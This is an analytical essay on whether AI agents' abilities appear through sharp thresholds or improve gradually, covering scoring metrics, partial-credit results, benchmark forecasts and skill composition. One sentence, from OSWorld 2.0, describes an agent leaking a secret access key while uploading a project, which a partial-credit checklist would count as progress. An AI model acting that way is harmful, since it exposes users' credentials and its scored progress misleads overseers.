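In a forum essay, *A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?*, Sourbut (2026) applies the same reasoning in reverse, inferring a law about agents' errors from the growth of their time horizons. Sourbut treats the human time that METR uses to measure tasks as a rough count of subtasks drawn from a large pool, some share of which the agent still can't do. Longer tasks contain more subtasks, so they are more likely to include one it can't do.

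On this view, METR's trend means that the share of subtasks the agent can't do halves every seven months. Meanwhile, developers have been training on exponentially growing amounts of data. Sourbut therefore concludes that subtask failures fall as a power law in data, and guesses that this is because agents tend to fail at subtasks unlike anything they have seen much of.

The arithmetic is right, but it gives very little support to the claim about data. Whenever one quantity grows exponentially and another shrinks exponentially, a power law relates them, whether or not either causes the other. Spending on chips or the number of AI researchers would fit just as well if they grew exponentially over the same years. The exponent α is the ratio of the two rates. If errors halve every seven months, α is 0.86 for an input that grows fourfold a year and 0.52 for one that grows tenfold a year.

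Those values are well above the 0.13 to 0.37 that Krajewski and colleagues found. One likely reason is that they kept the training method fixed while varying the scale, whereas METR's trend also reflects better training methods and longer reasoning before each action. Sourbut concedes that the theory doesn't easily account for the benefit of extra reasoning, which can improve an agent's results without any new training data.

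*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes nearly the same argument with computation in place of data. If error falls as a power law in computation, and computation grows exponentially, then horizons grow exponentially too. The paper cites an analysis that found a direct power law between horizon and training computation, although the analysis estimated some of its results from benchmark scores. This relationship is somewhat better evidence than two trends over time, but developers with more computation also tend to have more data and newer methods.

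A change in the growth of one input would separate these explanations. Sourbut expects such a change in the supply of computer-generated practice data, which may be growing about tenfold a year and could soon slow to about fourfold. If that data is the input that matters and α is 0.52, the horizon's doubling time should lengthen from seven months to nearly twelve. If horizons keep doubling every seven months after the slowdown, that would count against the theory.

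A 2% failure rate per subtask can mean that the agent has a 2% chance of failing any given subtask, or that it can never do a particular 2% of subtasks and always does the rest. Averaged over many tasks of n subtasks each, both give a success rate of 0.98ⁿ. In the first case, the agent's chance of success on a single task rises smoothly as it improves. In the second, that chance is zero until the agent masters the last subtask it was missing, and then it jumps to 100%, even while the average over all tasks rises smoothly.

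Sourbut mostly describes the second case but allows for subtasks that an agent manages only some of the time. An evaluator can tell the two apart by running an agent repeatedly on the same tasks. Missing abilities are the better explanation if the agent nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails at each task, while intermediate success rates on many tasks suggest random slips. Hu and colleagues' results for small models answering single questions fit the random-slip explanation better, because many questions that looked impossible had a tiny chance of success that grew with model size.

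## Whether the threshold comes from the way success is scored

Under the formula pⁿ, an agent gets credit only when every step is right. An evaluator who gave credit for each correct step would get a much flatter curve from the same runs. In their 2023 "mirage" paper, Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the choice of scoring method explains many of the sudden jumps reported in language models. If their argument carries over to agents, the competence threshold may come from how evaluators define a pass.

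### The case for a mirage

Suppose a correct answer is five tokens long, and the chance of getting each token right rises smoothly as models grow. An all-or-nothing score is that chance to the fifth power. Raising the per-token chance from 50% to 70% lifts the score from 3% to 17%, and raising it from 70% to 90% lifts the score to 59%. Scoring by the number of wrong tokens makes the two improvements look equal, because the expected number falls from 2.5 to 1.5 and then to 0.5. Schaeffer and colleagues use a version of this count called token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or change to turn the model's answer into the right one.

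Multiple-choice questions have no chain of steps, but a cut-off in the scoring can still produce a jump. The usual grade is 1 if the model gives the right option the highest probability and 0 if it doesn't. With two options, raising the probability on the right one from 49% to 51% changes the grade from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which in this case is the squared gap between 1 and the probability on the right option, improves only from 0.26 to 0.24.

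Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the idea on GPT-3 models, which multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers after seeing two worked examples. When only a fully correct answer counted, performance on the longer answers jumped at the largest model. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved gradually with model size.

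They then kept the all-or-nothing score and generated more test questions. Every model did better than chance, including the smallest, with 350 million parameters. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula predicts.

Schaeffer and colleagues also checked BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. At most five of its 39 preferred metrics showed signs of a jump on any task, for any model family. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had labelled by hand, over 92% appeared under either multiple-choice grade or exact string match, which requires the whole answer to match the target. The 92% would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two metrics, since a jump can only appear under a metric that somebody calculated. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, so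 jumps could have appeared under other metrics.

Schaeffer and colleagues got more direct evidence by rescoring outputs from Google's LaMDA models, which had been published. They took tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped under the multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. But Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in their survey of the debate, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, count only three tasks in this test and note that one of them showed no jump under the original grade either.

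Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in image models, which nobody had thought of as having emergent abilities. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead scored the networks by the share of images whose error was below a chosen cut-off, an "ability" appeared suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed the same kind of jump when success required getting every character in a short sequence right. These experiments show that the choice of score can make smooth improvement look like a jump, but not that any particular jump in a language model arose that way.

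Chance may account for some of the others. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families, which makes nearly 90,000 combinations (the paper puts the number at a million). Among that many curves, a few will look like jumps by chance alone. Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming language models can't have emergent abilities.

### Linked errors and wrong answers

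Schaeffer and colleagues' mathematical model multiplies token probabilities as if errors were independent. They concede in a footnote that "the independence assumption is not true", and in an appendix they call the assumption of a constant error rate "empirically false". They defend the model as an approximation whose curves look like the published ones.

This admission doesn't undermine the rescoring experiments, because they compare two scores for the same output and don't need errors to be independent. The prediction about length is less secure, because correlated errors can make accuracy fall more slowly than the formula predicts. The GPT-3 results followed the geometric pattern fairly well for answers of up to five tokens, but an agent's run may have hundreds of steps.

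Berti and colleagues object to token edit distance for a different reason, which is that it rewards wrong answers. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724. An answer of 2,724 has only one wrong token, so it scores almost as well as the correct answer even though it is off by 7,000. An answer of 9,723, which is off by one, would get the same score. In their view, the metric measures how much an answer looks like the right one, which is weak evidence of whether the model can add.

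This is a good reason not to use edit distance to measure arithmetic skill, but a weaker reason to reject the mirage argument, which requires only that some quantity improves smoothly before the model starts getting full answers right. A model that gets three of four digits right is probably closer to getting all four than one that gets none, even though neither answer is usable.

Berti and colleagues also object to the logarithmic vertical axis on the chart from the larger test sets. It makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look like one more modest step, and they ask why anyone would deny that this is a significant jump. The two sides are mostly addressing different questions. The logarithmic chart is the right one for finding out whether small models were already improving, and the ordinary chart for finding out when a model becomes useful.

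Berti and colleagues' criticism of the BIG-Bench analysis is more damaging. They say it counts a curve as a jump only if the total rise is at least 100 times the typical difference between neighbouring models. Four models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would have a ratio of 8.5, so the analysis would miss a curve that most people would call a jump. The finding about 39 metrics depends on that cut-off, but the hand-labelled list doesn't. They also collect jumps that persist under smooth scores, which suggest that some models lack a skill altogether.

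### When half the work has value

An agent's task usually has a user, and the user's purpose often determines which of the two scores to use, though for arithmetic the choice can seem like a matter of taste. If an agent has to pay a supplier $9,724 and sends $2,724, it hasn't made the payment. A program that crashes on startup is worth little to a customer even if 95% of its lines are correct. But an agent that is asked to find 20 relevant court cases and finds 12 has done something useful.

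Many tasks fall in between. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 computer tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, includes filing an expense claim. The agent has to read the reimbursement rules, find receipts in an email account, match them to bank charges, look up the employee's details in an earlier report, notice an inconsistency, ask the user about it and submit the form. A new email may change the claim while the agent is working. The benchmark checks the final state of each task against an average of 27 requirements, and reports both the share of tasks in which the agent meets all of them and the average partial credit.

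If nobody checks the claim before it goes to the finance department, one wrong amount could get it rejected. If the employee will finish it, the partial credit matters, but how much depends on how long it takes to find the mistakes, which neither score measures. Suppose the claim would take the employee 100 minutes and the agent gets 80% of it right. If checking takes 30 minutes and fixing the rest takes 20, the agent has saved the employee 50 minutes. If checking takes 90 minutes and the same fixes are needed, the employee has lost 10.

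Partial work can also do harm. *OSWorld 2.0* describes an agent that uploads a project to a code-hosting site and, in doing so, leaks a secret access key stored in one of the files. A checklist that covered only the upload would count this as progress.

A strict score can reject work that any reasonable user would accept. *OSWorld 2.0* audited its checks for cases where harmless formatting differences caused a correct solution to lose marks. These false failures compound just as an agent's own errors do. If each task required passing 27 checks, and each check wrongly failed a correct result 1% of the time, independently, a flawless agent would pass only 76% of its tasks.

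The pass mark is sometimes arbitrary. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* counts a task as solved if the agent earns at least 95% of the available credit. Raising the pass mark to 100% lowers the share of tasks Grok 4.5 solves from 28.3% to 19.6%, and the average across all 17 models from 6.4% to 3.2%. Whether the last 5% matters depends on what the agent failed to do, and a single pass mark for 46 very different tasks can't account for that.

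Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and that they know of no studies measuring whether people's judgements have thresholds. This question matters more for agents that do paid work than it did for GPT-3's arithmetic.

### Full and partial scores for the same runs

Several agent benchmarks now publish both scores, so readers can see how results change when only the scoring does. The table shows results from *OSWorld 2.0*, with a limit of 500 steps per task. The first three models could take several actions at a time, and the others took one at a time. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that a completed task earns full credit.

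| Model | Tasks completed | Average partial credit | Average credit on uncompleted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | 19% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | 18% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% | 19% |

Partial credit makes the differences between these models sharper, the opposite of what we would expect if the mirage argument applied in its simplest form. The three weakest models each earn about 22% of the credit and the next earns 41.5%, a gap of 19 percentage points, while the same gap in completed tasks is under four points. These models are all near the bottom of the all-or-nothing curve, where even a large improvement in the work adds few completed tasks. The all-or-nothing score therefore hides a jump, though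 seven models from different developers are too few to show where a threshold might lie.

The last column shows that even the best model earned only 43% of the credit on the tasks it didn't complete. Its typical failure was therefore far from success, which counts against the popular view that agents usually fail at the last step. The figures for other leading models are similar. In the October version of the command-line benchmark, Li and colleagues gave GPT-6-astra an average score of 0.69 out of 1 and found that it fully solved 42.9% of the 77 tasks, so it averaged about 0.46 on the rest.

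Near-misses were more common than passes in the original *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*. Of its 782 runs, 90 earned between 75% and 95% of the credit, while 50 passed. Another 241 earned less than 5%. Kimi K2.6 solved none of the tasks but had five near-misses, including one at 94%, and earned a quarter of the available credit overall. Grok 4.20 also solved none and earned only a tenth. If the pass mark had been 100%, ten of the 17 models would have passed no tasks.

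The two scores also provide a rough test of the formula. If an agent passed each of the 27 requirements in a typical *OSWorld 2.0* task independently, at Claude Opus 4.8's average rate of 54.8%, it would meet all of them less than once in ten million tasks. Opus 4.8 met them all on about one task in five. Passed requirements are therefore heavily concentrated in certain tasks. Some tasks are much easier than others, and requirements within a task depend on one another, since an agent that misses an important email will fail every check that relies on it. The published averages can't separate these two causes, but in either case, raising average partial credit to a power won't correctly estimate the rate of completed tasks.

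Partial credit doesn't determine the completion rate. An agent that finishes a third of its tasks perfectly and abandons the rest can earn the same credit as one that does a third of every task and completes none. Four of the configurations in *OSWorld 2.0* earned almost the same partial credit, between 48.9% and 49.5%, but completed from 13.0% to 18.5% of the tasks. That difference is about six tasks, so luck could explain some of it. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, the rank correlation between models' pass rates and their average credit was 0.74, which is strong but still allows some models to rank differently on the two measures.

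Scores on some tasks stay low even when the evaluator gives partial credit. On nine of the 77 tasks that Li and colleagues ran, none of the 15 models earned more than a fifth of the credit. Eight of the nine required the agent to find and repair faults in a broken analysis. Partial credit should have shown progress on these tasks if the models had made much. But on the longest tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, which take a person more than 163 minutes, the completion rate fell to zero for every model plotted while partial credit stayed high, so the zero rate is partly due to the scoring.

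### Sharp and still predictable

A steep rise in success can be unsurprising. Berti and colleagues give three-digit addition as a striking example of a jump, using figures from a 2022 paper by Ganguli and colleagues. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8% and one with 175 billion got 80%. On an ordinary chart, the ability seems to appear suddenly.

−ln(success) fell from 4.6 to 2.5 between the two smaller models. If it keeps falling along the same power law, the largest model's predicted success rate is 71%, so someone with only the two weak results could have foreseen most of the jump. The calculation is fragile because rounding in the published 1% and 8% could move the prediction anywhere from 60% to 83%, and because it is easy to pick the right curve once the answer is known. Still, even a prediction of 60% would have been a clear warning.

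OpenAI used the same kind of curve to forecast GPT-4's HumanEval results. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, it registered its predictions before training had finished. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one shown in the report, and almost as good for the other five. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

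The method works only on problems that every model, including the smallest, solves at least once in a large number of attempts. That excludes the problems on which a threshold would be most surprising. The report also describes a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which earlier models did worse as they got bigger. GPT-4 reversed this trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have given the wrong prediction.

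In their 2025 study of the Pythia models, Schaeffer and colleagues held out the results of the model trained with the most computation and predicted them from models trained with less. On school mathematics problems, forecasts from training computation became reliable only when they included models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's computation. The error in −ln(success) then levelled off at around 10%. For a model that truly succeeds 10% of the time, this error would put the forecast between roughly 8% and 13%.

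They also tried a smoother predictor, the probability that a model assigns to a written-out correct solution. The fitted relationship between this probability and the success rate was already stable with models that used 100,000 times less compute than the target model, but the resulting forecasts were only about as accurate as the others.

According to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they also depend on how much probability the model assigns to the wrong options. A model that assigns a 30% probability to the right option will pick it if the other three get 24%, 23% and 23%, but not if one of them gets 40%. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong options will change, as well as that of the right one.

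*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* predicted performance, including that of agents, from models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming instead of from training computation. It reduced these scores to a few measures of general ability, one of which accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models. The researchers first tried four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including word unscrambling and two-digit multiplication. They fitted S-shaped curves to the results of weaker models, many of them barely better than guessing, and could often predict where stronger models' scores would start to rise sharply. Predictions from training computation were much less accurate. The researchers registered their curves in May 2024. When they checked them that September against 20 newer models, including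 Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, the curves still fit.

The same method predicted how GPT-4 and Claude 2 would score on AgentBench, and how GPT-4 would score on AgentBoard, from models that scored more than ten percentage points lower. Programming skill was the most informative input. This was early evidence that agents' success can be predicted, but it rests on one or two held-out models per benchmark. The method also needs the new model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer can use it to predict how a finished model will do as an agent, but it isn't enough by itself to predict when such a model will arrive.

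### How forecasts of agent scores have fared

More recent work has extended this kind of prediction to training. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents by trial and error on mathematics, software repair, web browsing and app use, varying the amount of each kind of training data. They kept the usual all-or-nothing success rate but plotted −ln(success), and the results fell close to power laws. In their main mathematics and coding experiments, adding new practice environments helped most (exponent 0.41), followed by new tasks (0.26) and repeated attempts at the same tasks (0.11).

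So a smooth curve doesn't require partial credit, provided the agent succeeds often enough for someone to measure its success rate. The fits are less impressive as forecasts because each curve has three adjustable numbers and usually only six points, spread over a 32-fold range of data. He and colleagues claim only that the order of the exponents is reliable, and say the exact values depend on the setting.

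*MobileLLM-R2* (2026) addresses the practical problem of predicting, partway through a long training run, how well a model will eventually use tools when it can't yet work as an agent. The researchers saved a copy of the model every 50,000 training steps, gave each copy the same further training and measured its score on a test of tool use. They then fitted a formula that predicts this score from the unfinished model's results on 20 simpler tests.

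Smooth curves also describe how agents improve within a long run. *EdgeBench* (2026) followed five leading agents for about 38,000 hours in total on 134 tasks, with at least 12 hours per task to learn from feedback. Their improvement closely followed an S-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale. Benchmark scores tend to follow the same kind of curve when developers scale up a model's initial training.

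In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (February 2025) tried to predict how well the best agents would perform a year later, which none of these curves had to do. By then, developers might have changed their methods as well as their models. They first extended the trend in leading models' Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' replies and choose the better one. They then used an S-shaped curve to convert ratings into benchmark scores. On past results from ordinary language tests, this approach had a typical error of about 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for extending each benchmark's own trend over time.

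Where they could, they made one forecast for a simple harness and another for the best harness anyone had built. The AI Digest separately surveyed 421 people about where scores would stand at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their answers with the results. The table shows both sets of forecasts next to the outcome. SWE-bench Verified tests software repair, Cybench tests hacking skills, OSWorld is the shorter predecessor of *OSWorld 2.0*, and RE-Bench tests machine-learning research on a scale where 1 matches human experts.

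| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues, for January 2026 (simple / best harness) | Median survey answer, for end of 2025 | Best result at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% / 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% / 66% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | no forecast | 60% | 72.6% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 (simple only) | 1.1 | 1.13 |

Forecasts for the best agents were six or seven percentage points too high on software repair and 16 to 20 too low on Cybench, a hacking test. These forecasts were useful despite the errors. Survey respondents started from a best Cybench score of 35%, so they expected rapid progress there but still underestimated it. Epoch AI suggests that many ignored the existing trend, and that many also expected developers to be reluctant to publish high hacking scores.

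RE-Bench gives continuous credit for how much the agent improves a piece of research code, so it should have been the easiest benchmark to predict if all-or-nothing scoring were the main obstacle. Pimpale and colleagues predicted it less accurately than software repair. Their best guess was that agents would match the experts around December 2026, but agents did so about a year earlier. The actual date was within their 95% interval, but that interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. The comparison is a little unfair to them because they had data from only a simple harness, and the final score covers five of the seven problems.

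Forecasts of agents' time horizons have a mixed record as well. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reviews the AI Futures Project's own forecasts from AI 2027, a scenario about rapid AI progress. METR's 80% time horizon for coding, measured by how long tasks take a skilled human, was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model. But it was growing at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph the group originally published, which contained an error.

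Most of these forecasts were for benchmarks on which agents already succeeded fairly often. When the survey opened, the best score was at least 55% on SWE-bench Verified and 24.5% on OSWorld. Predicting further improvement from scores like these is much easier than predicting when improvement will start. FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems in the same survey, came closer to testing the harder kind of prediction. The best score was 2%, or 24% counting OpenAI's new o3 model, and the median forecast of 40% was almost exactly right. But respondents who knew about o3 also knew that improvement had already started.

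Pimpale and colleagues were also predicting averages over many tasks. They cite David Owen's earlier finding that overall performance on BIG-Bench was predictable from computation, while performance on individual tasks was not. A good forecast of the average over 500 software repairs may be of little use to a business that wants an agent for one particular job.

### A real threshold with a gradual cause

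Gradual, predictable improvement in an agent can still produce a real threshold in its consequences. Suppose a firm is deciding whether to let an agent pay its suppliers without supervision. Each correct payment saves $50 of staff time, and each wrong one costs $950 to fix. The firm breaks even when the agent gets 95% of payments right. At 90% it would lose an average of $50 per payment, so it doesn't use the agent at all. At 98% it would gain an average of $30 per payment, so it hands over the whole job.

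If paying a supplier takes ten steps, the formula implies that step reliability has to rise only from 98.95% to 99.80% for the agent's success rate on the whole task to rise from 90% to 98%. At the pace of METR's trend, that would take about 17 months. At some point in those months the firm would go from not using the agent at all to using it fully, even though the agent would be improving no faster than before.

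The threshold in this example comes from the cost of a wrong payment, so a more generous score wouldn't remove it. Partial credit would be useful, though, because a record of which steps the agent got wrong, and how often, would help the firm estimate well in advance when the agent might be good enough. That estimate would depend on the errors continuing to fall at the same rate, and the firm would still have to test the agent on complete payments before trusting it with the money.

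## When a missing skill sets the floor

An agent that can't do one necessary step will fail however good it is at the others. If the agent in the calendar repair gets each of nine steps right 99% of the time, but gets the tenth, the time-zone edit, right only 1% of the time, its end-to-end success rate is 0.99⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.9%.

An agent that gets each of the ten steps right 62.5% of the time would also finish the repair in 0.9% of runs. It would have to improve at every step, whereas the agent with one bad step needs only one component skill.

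End-to-end success is proportional to the reliability of the weak step, so an agent that gradually gets better at time zones will gradually get better at the repair. A weak skill therefore creates a threshold only if models acquire the skill suddenly. An all-or-nothing score can make gradual learning look sudden, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued, so the best evidence of sudden learning comes from jumps that remain under smoother scores.

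### Jumps under smooth scores

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by their loss instead of their size. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested a saved copy about every 43 billion tokens. On eight of their 12 tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU and C-Eval, which are sets of multiple-choice exam questions, and the GSM8K mathematics problems in two languages. On these, models of all three sizes stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

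For the two sets of exam questions, Du and colleagues also tried smoother scores. The average probability that the models gave to the right answer stayed flat until the same point. The Brier score improved earlier, but only because the models became less confident in wrong answers. It improved only towards 0.75, which is what a model gets by giving each of four options a 25% chance.

This is good evidence that the flat stretch was real, at least for the exam questions. The mathematics scores still required an exact answer, so rare successes could have gone unnoticed there. Scores climbed gradually after the threshold, so only the start of the improvement was sudden. The figure of 2.2 applies only to these models, because loss depends on the training text and on how a model divides text into tokens.

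Nobody has shown which skill the models were missing. It may have been answering in the multiple-choice format, but Du and colleagues note that scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. They suspect that the four tests on which scores improved late were simply harder.

### Two groups of models

Researchers usually train one model of each size, so a jump between two sizes could be partly luck. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had largely learned to add the longer numbers and one that had not.

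As the models grew, the share of models that scored above 20% mostly rose gradually, while the most common score jumped. A researcher who trained one model per size would probably have seen a breakthrough, but at a size that depended on the random seed.

Zhao and colleagues then replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous score, the loss on the token the model predicted worst in each answer. The models still fell into two groups. Success also required at least three layers. Successful models appeared abruptly at that size, although most three-layer models still failed.

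Their experiment with MMLU comes closer to showing the effect of an identifiable missing skill. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and retrained it on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. When 5% of the mixture was MMLU questions, most copies scored almost zero. At 10%, some copies still scored almost zero and the rest scored 25% or more. Above 20%, every copy scored around 25% or better.

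A score of zero is worse than guessing. The copy never learned to reply with one of the options, so it got no credit for whatever it knew about the subject. The two groups also appeared in the loss on MMLU, but not in the overall training loss, whose distribution across copies had a single smooth peak. A developer watching only the overall loss could not have told which copies had the skill.

These models were small or partly reset, and retraining didn't restore the original model's full ability. Still, the results suggest that a skill can be present or absent in any one model even when the chance of acquiring it changes gradually with scale. Two agents built with the same amount of computation could then fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

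### Transitions during training

A single model can also acquire a skill abruptly as it trains. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on the internal workings of neural networks and concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all.

One of their main examples is a 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues of induction heads, the parts of a language model that continue repeated sequences. If "A B C" appeared earlier and "A B" appears again, they help the model predict "C". The heads formed between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens into training. To measure their effect, Olsson and colleagues subtracted the loss on the 50th token of a text from the loss on the 500th, which shows how much the model benefits from the extra context. This continuous score changed abruptly in the same period, while the overall loss curve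 showed only a small bump.

Olsson and colleagues then built part of the mechanism into the network's design. One-layer models gained an ability to learn from context that they otherwise never developed, and deeper models gained it earlier. This is stronger evidence than a sudden jump in performance, because adding the missing part produced the skill.

In a 2026 study, Kangaslahti and colleagues grouped training examples whose losses fell in similar ways. The groups matched concepts that the model learned abruptly, even though the overall loss showed no sudden change at those times.

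Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, report a sudden shift from fragments to real words in a model with 3.6 million parameters trained on Shakespeare. This is weaker evidence because the model wrote one character at a time, and a word counts as correct only if every character is right. Gradual gains in per-character accuracy, multiplied across a word, could therefore have produced much of the jump.

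A sudden gain in a skill can have a gradual cause inside the network. Some small networks trained on modular arithmetic (the kind used for adding hours on a clock) fit their training examples early, stay near chance on new ones for a long time, and then rapidly start getting them right. Researchers found that the mechanism for the correct method had been growing throughout the period of near-chance performance. In principle, developers could monitor this growth to anticipate a skill. But Barez and colleagues point out that in nearly all such demonstrations, researchers study the finished mechanism first and then look for it in earlier copies of the model.

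### How skills combine

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, followed several skills at once in an image generator. The model had to draw circles or triangles that were red or blue and large or small. They trained it on four of the eight combinations and asked it to draw the others. It learned rough shapes and sizes by about the fourth pass through the training data, but it kept drawing mostly in red until the tenth. It could not draw small blue triangles, which differed in two respects from anything in the training data, until around the 40th pass.

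The average of the model's scores for shape, colour and size rose smoothly, while their product stayed low until the model had learned colour, then rose sharply. Okawa and colleagues define success as this product, so the experiment can't test whether skills multiply. It does show one late skill holding back a combination after the model had learned the other skills.

They also give a simple formula for a model that has to learn n separate skills. If it has a chance p of learning each missing skill at every time step, and never forgets one, the chance that it has learned all of them by time t is

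(1 − (1 − p)^t)ⁿ

The table uses a p of 1%.

| Skills needed | Time to a 10% chance | Time to a 90% chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 229 | 21.9 |
| 10 | 157 | 454 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 376 | 682 | 1.8 |

In this formula, needing more skills makes the rise steeper on a logarithmic axis. Needing more steps never did so under the power law for step errors, because those errors fell much more slowly than the chance of a missing skill falls here. The formula gives the chance that a model has every skill, but any single model would go from failure to success when it learned the last one.

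Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, describe a more gradual rise in competence. They assume that understanding a text takes a random set of skills. A model's competence on a skill is the share of questions it answers correctly about texts that need that skill, and its competence on a pair is the same share for texts that need both. They prove that if a model's avoidable loss halves, its competence on pairs is at least the level their method guaranteed for single skills before the halving. Under a typical scaling law, halving the avoidable loss takes about ten times the scale, and another tenfold increase extends the same guarantee to sets of four skills.

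The proof joins pieces of text in pairs and counts a pair as a failure if the model makes a mistake in either half. Pairing at most doubles the failure rate, and halving the loss brings it back down. The horizon formula has the same trade-off, since halving the error rate doubles the number of steps an agent can manage.

Models also need more than memorization to combine skills competently. With 10,000 skills there are over 400 trillion sets of four, far too many for a training corpus to contain. Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence" because performance on most tasks improves gradually with scale.

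The theory's guarantee covers only most skills and combinations, so a few skills could remain poor. An agent could improve steadily on average and still fail every task that needed one of those few. The theory also assumes that a model's mistakes on simple questions about a text closely track its avoidable loss, which may not hold for the work agents do.

### Testing whether skills multiply

Multiplying separate accuracies predicts combined success only if each skill works as well in combination as it does alone and failures are independent. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tests this prediction by teaching small language models single operations, such as shifting a row of digits to the left or editing one field of a record. Each operation is learned as a block of 20 vectors that go in front of the input, and the model itself doesn't change.

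On the record edits, every skill in the comparison was at least 90% accurate alone, so applying two together should have succeeded at least 81% of the time. When a model had to apply both in one call, average accuracy was between 1.1% and 7.6%, depending on the model. When it applied one, wrote out the result and applied the other in a second call, average accuracy was at least 99%. On the digit tasks, accuracy for all 27 ordered pairs of skills was significantly below the product of the two skills' separate accuracies.

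The failures depended on which skills had been trained together. The new digit skills had a median accuracy of 100% when combined with operations that had appeared alongside them in training. In another test on two models, skills combined with the partners they were trained with reached median accuracies of 98.0% and 95.3%. Replacing each partner with a separately learned block that did the same operation cut the medians to 12.7% and 0.5%, although every replacement was at least 90% accurate on its own.

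Learned blocks like these are artificial skills. Agents usually work more like the two-call version, because they write down the result of each step before starting the next. The product may therefore be a reasonable guide to reliability across an agent's steps, but an evaluator who measured two skills separately would overestimate the reliability of a step that needs both at once.

Robots show a similar shortfall. In *ATOM-Bench*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained robot-control models on single skills, such as pouring or choosing an object by colour, and then gave them new tasks that combined several. On a one-armed robot, the best model averaged 83.3% on the separate skills that the combined tasks needed, but completed only 15.8% of its attempts at those tasks. If a task needed five skills at 83.3% each, multiplying the scores would give 40%. Comparing 15.8% with 40% overstates the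 gap, because the 83.3% includes partial credit. With partial credit, the combined tasks averaged 30.4%.

Tests that allow several attempts can make a model seem worse at combining skills than it is. Liu and colleagues give the example of two independent problems that a model solves half the time each. With two attempts at each problem separately, the chance of solving both is 56.25%. With two attempts at a combined problem, it is only 43.75%, because one attempt has to get both parts right. Only single-attempt accuracies therefore provide a fair test of whether accuracy on the combined problem equals the product of the separate accuracies.

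### Running the same task many times

Several benchmarks now publish the results of repeated runs, which help separate the two mechanisms. Mixed results on a task point to random slips, while failure on every run points to a missing skill. *CWE-bench* (2026) tests agents on repairing security flaws in software, *Bank-World* (2026) on banking work, and *GameLogicBench* (2026) on programming the rules of games. The table converts their results into the share of tasks that each agent never, sometimes or always completed. More runs per task make mixed results more likely, so agents are comparable only within a benchmark.

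| Benchmark and agent | Runs per task | Never | Sometimes | Always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CWE-bench*, GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 27% | 18% | 55% |
| *CWE-bench*, Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 21% | 26% | 53% |
| *CWE-bench*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4 | 26% | 37% | 37% |
| *Bank-World*, Sol | 8 | 20% | 48% | 32% |
| *Bank-World*, Gemini | 8 | 24% | 76% | 0% |
| *GameLogicBench*, Qwen-3.8-Max | 3 | 38% | 35% | 28% |
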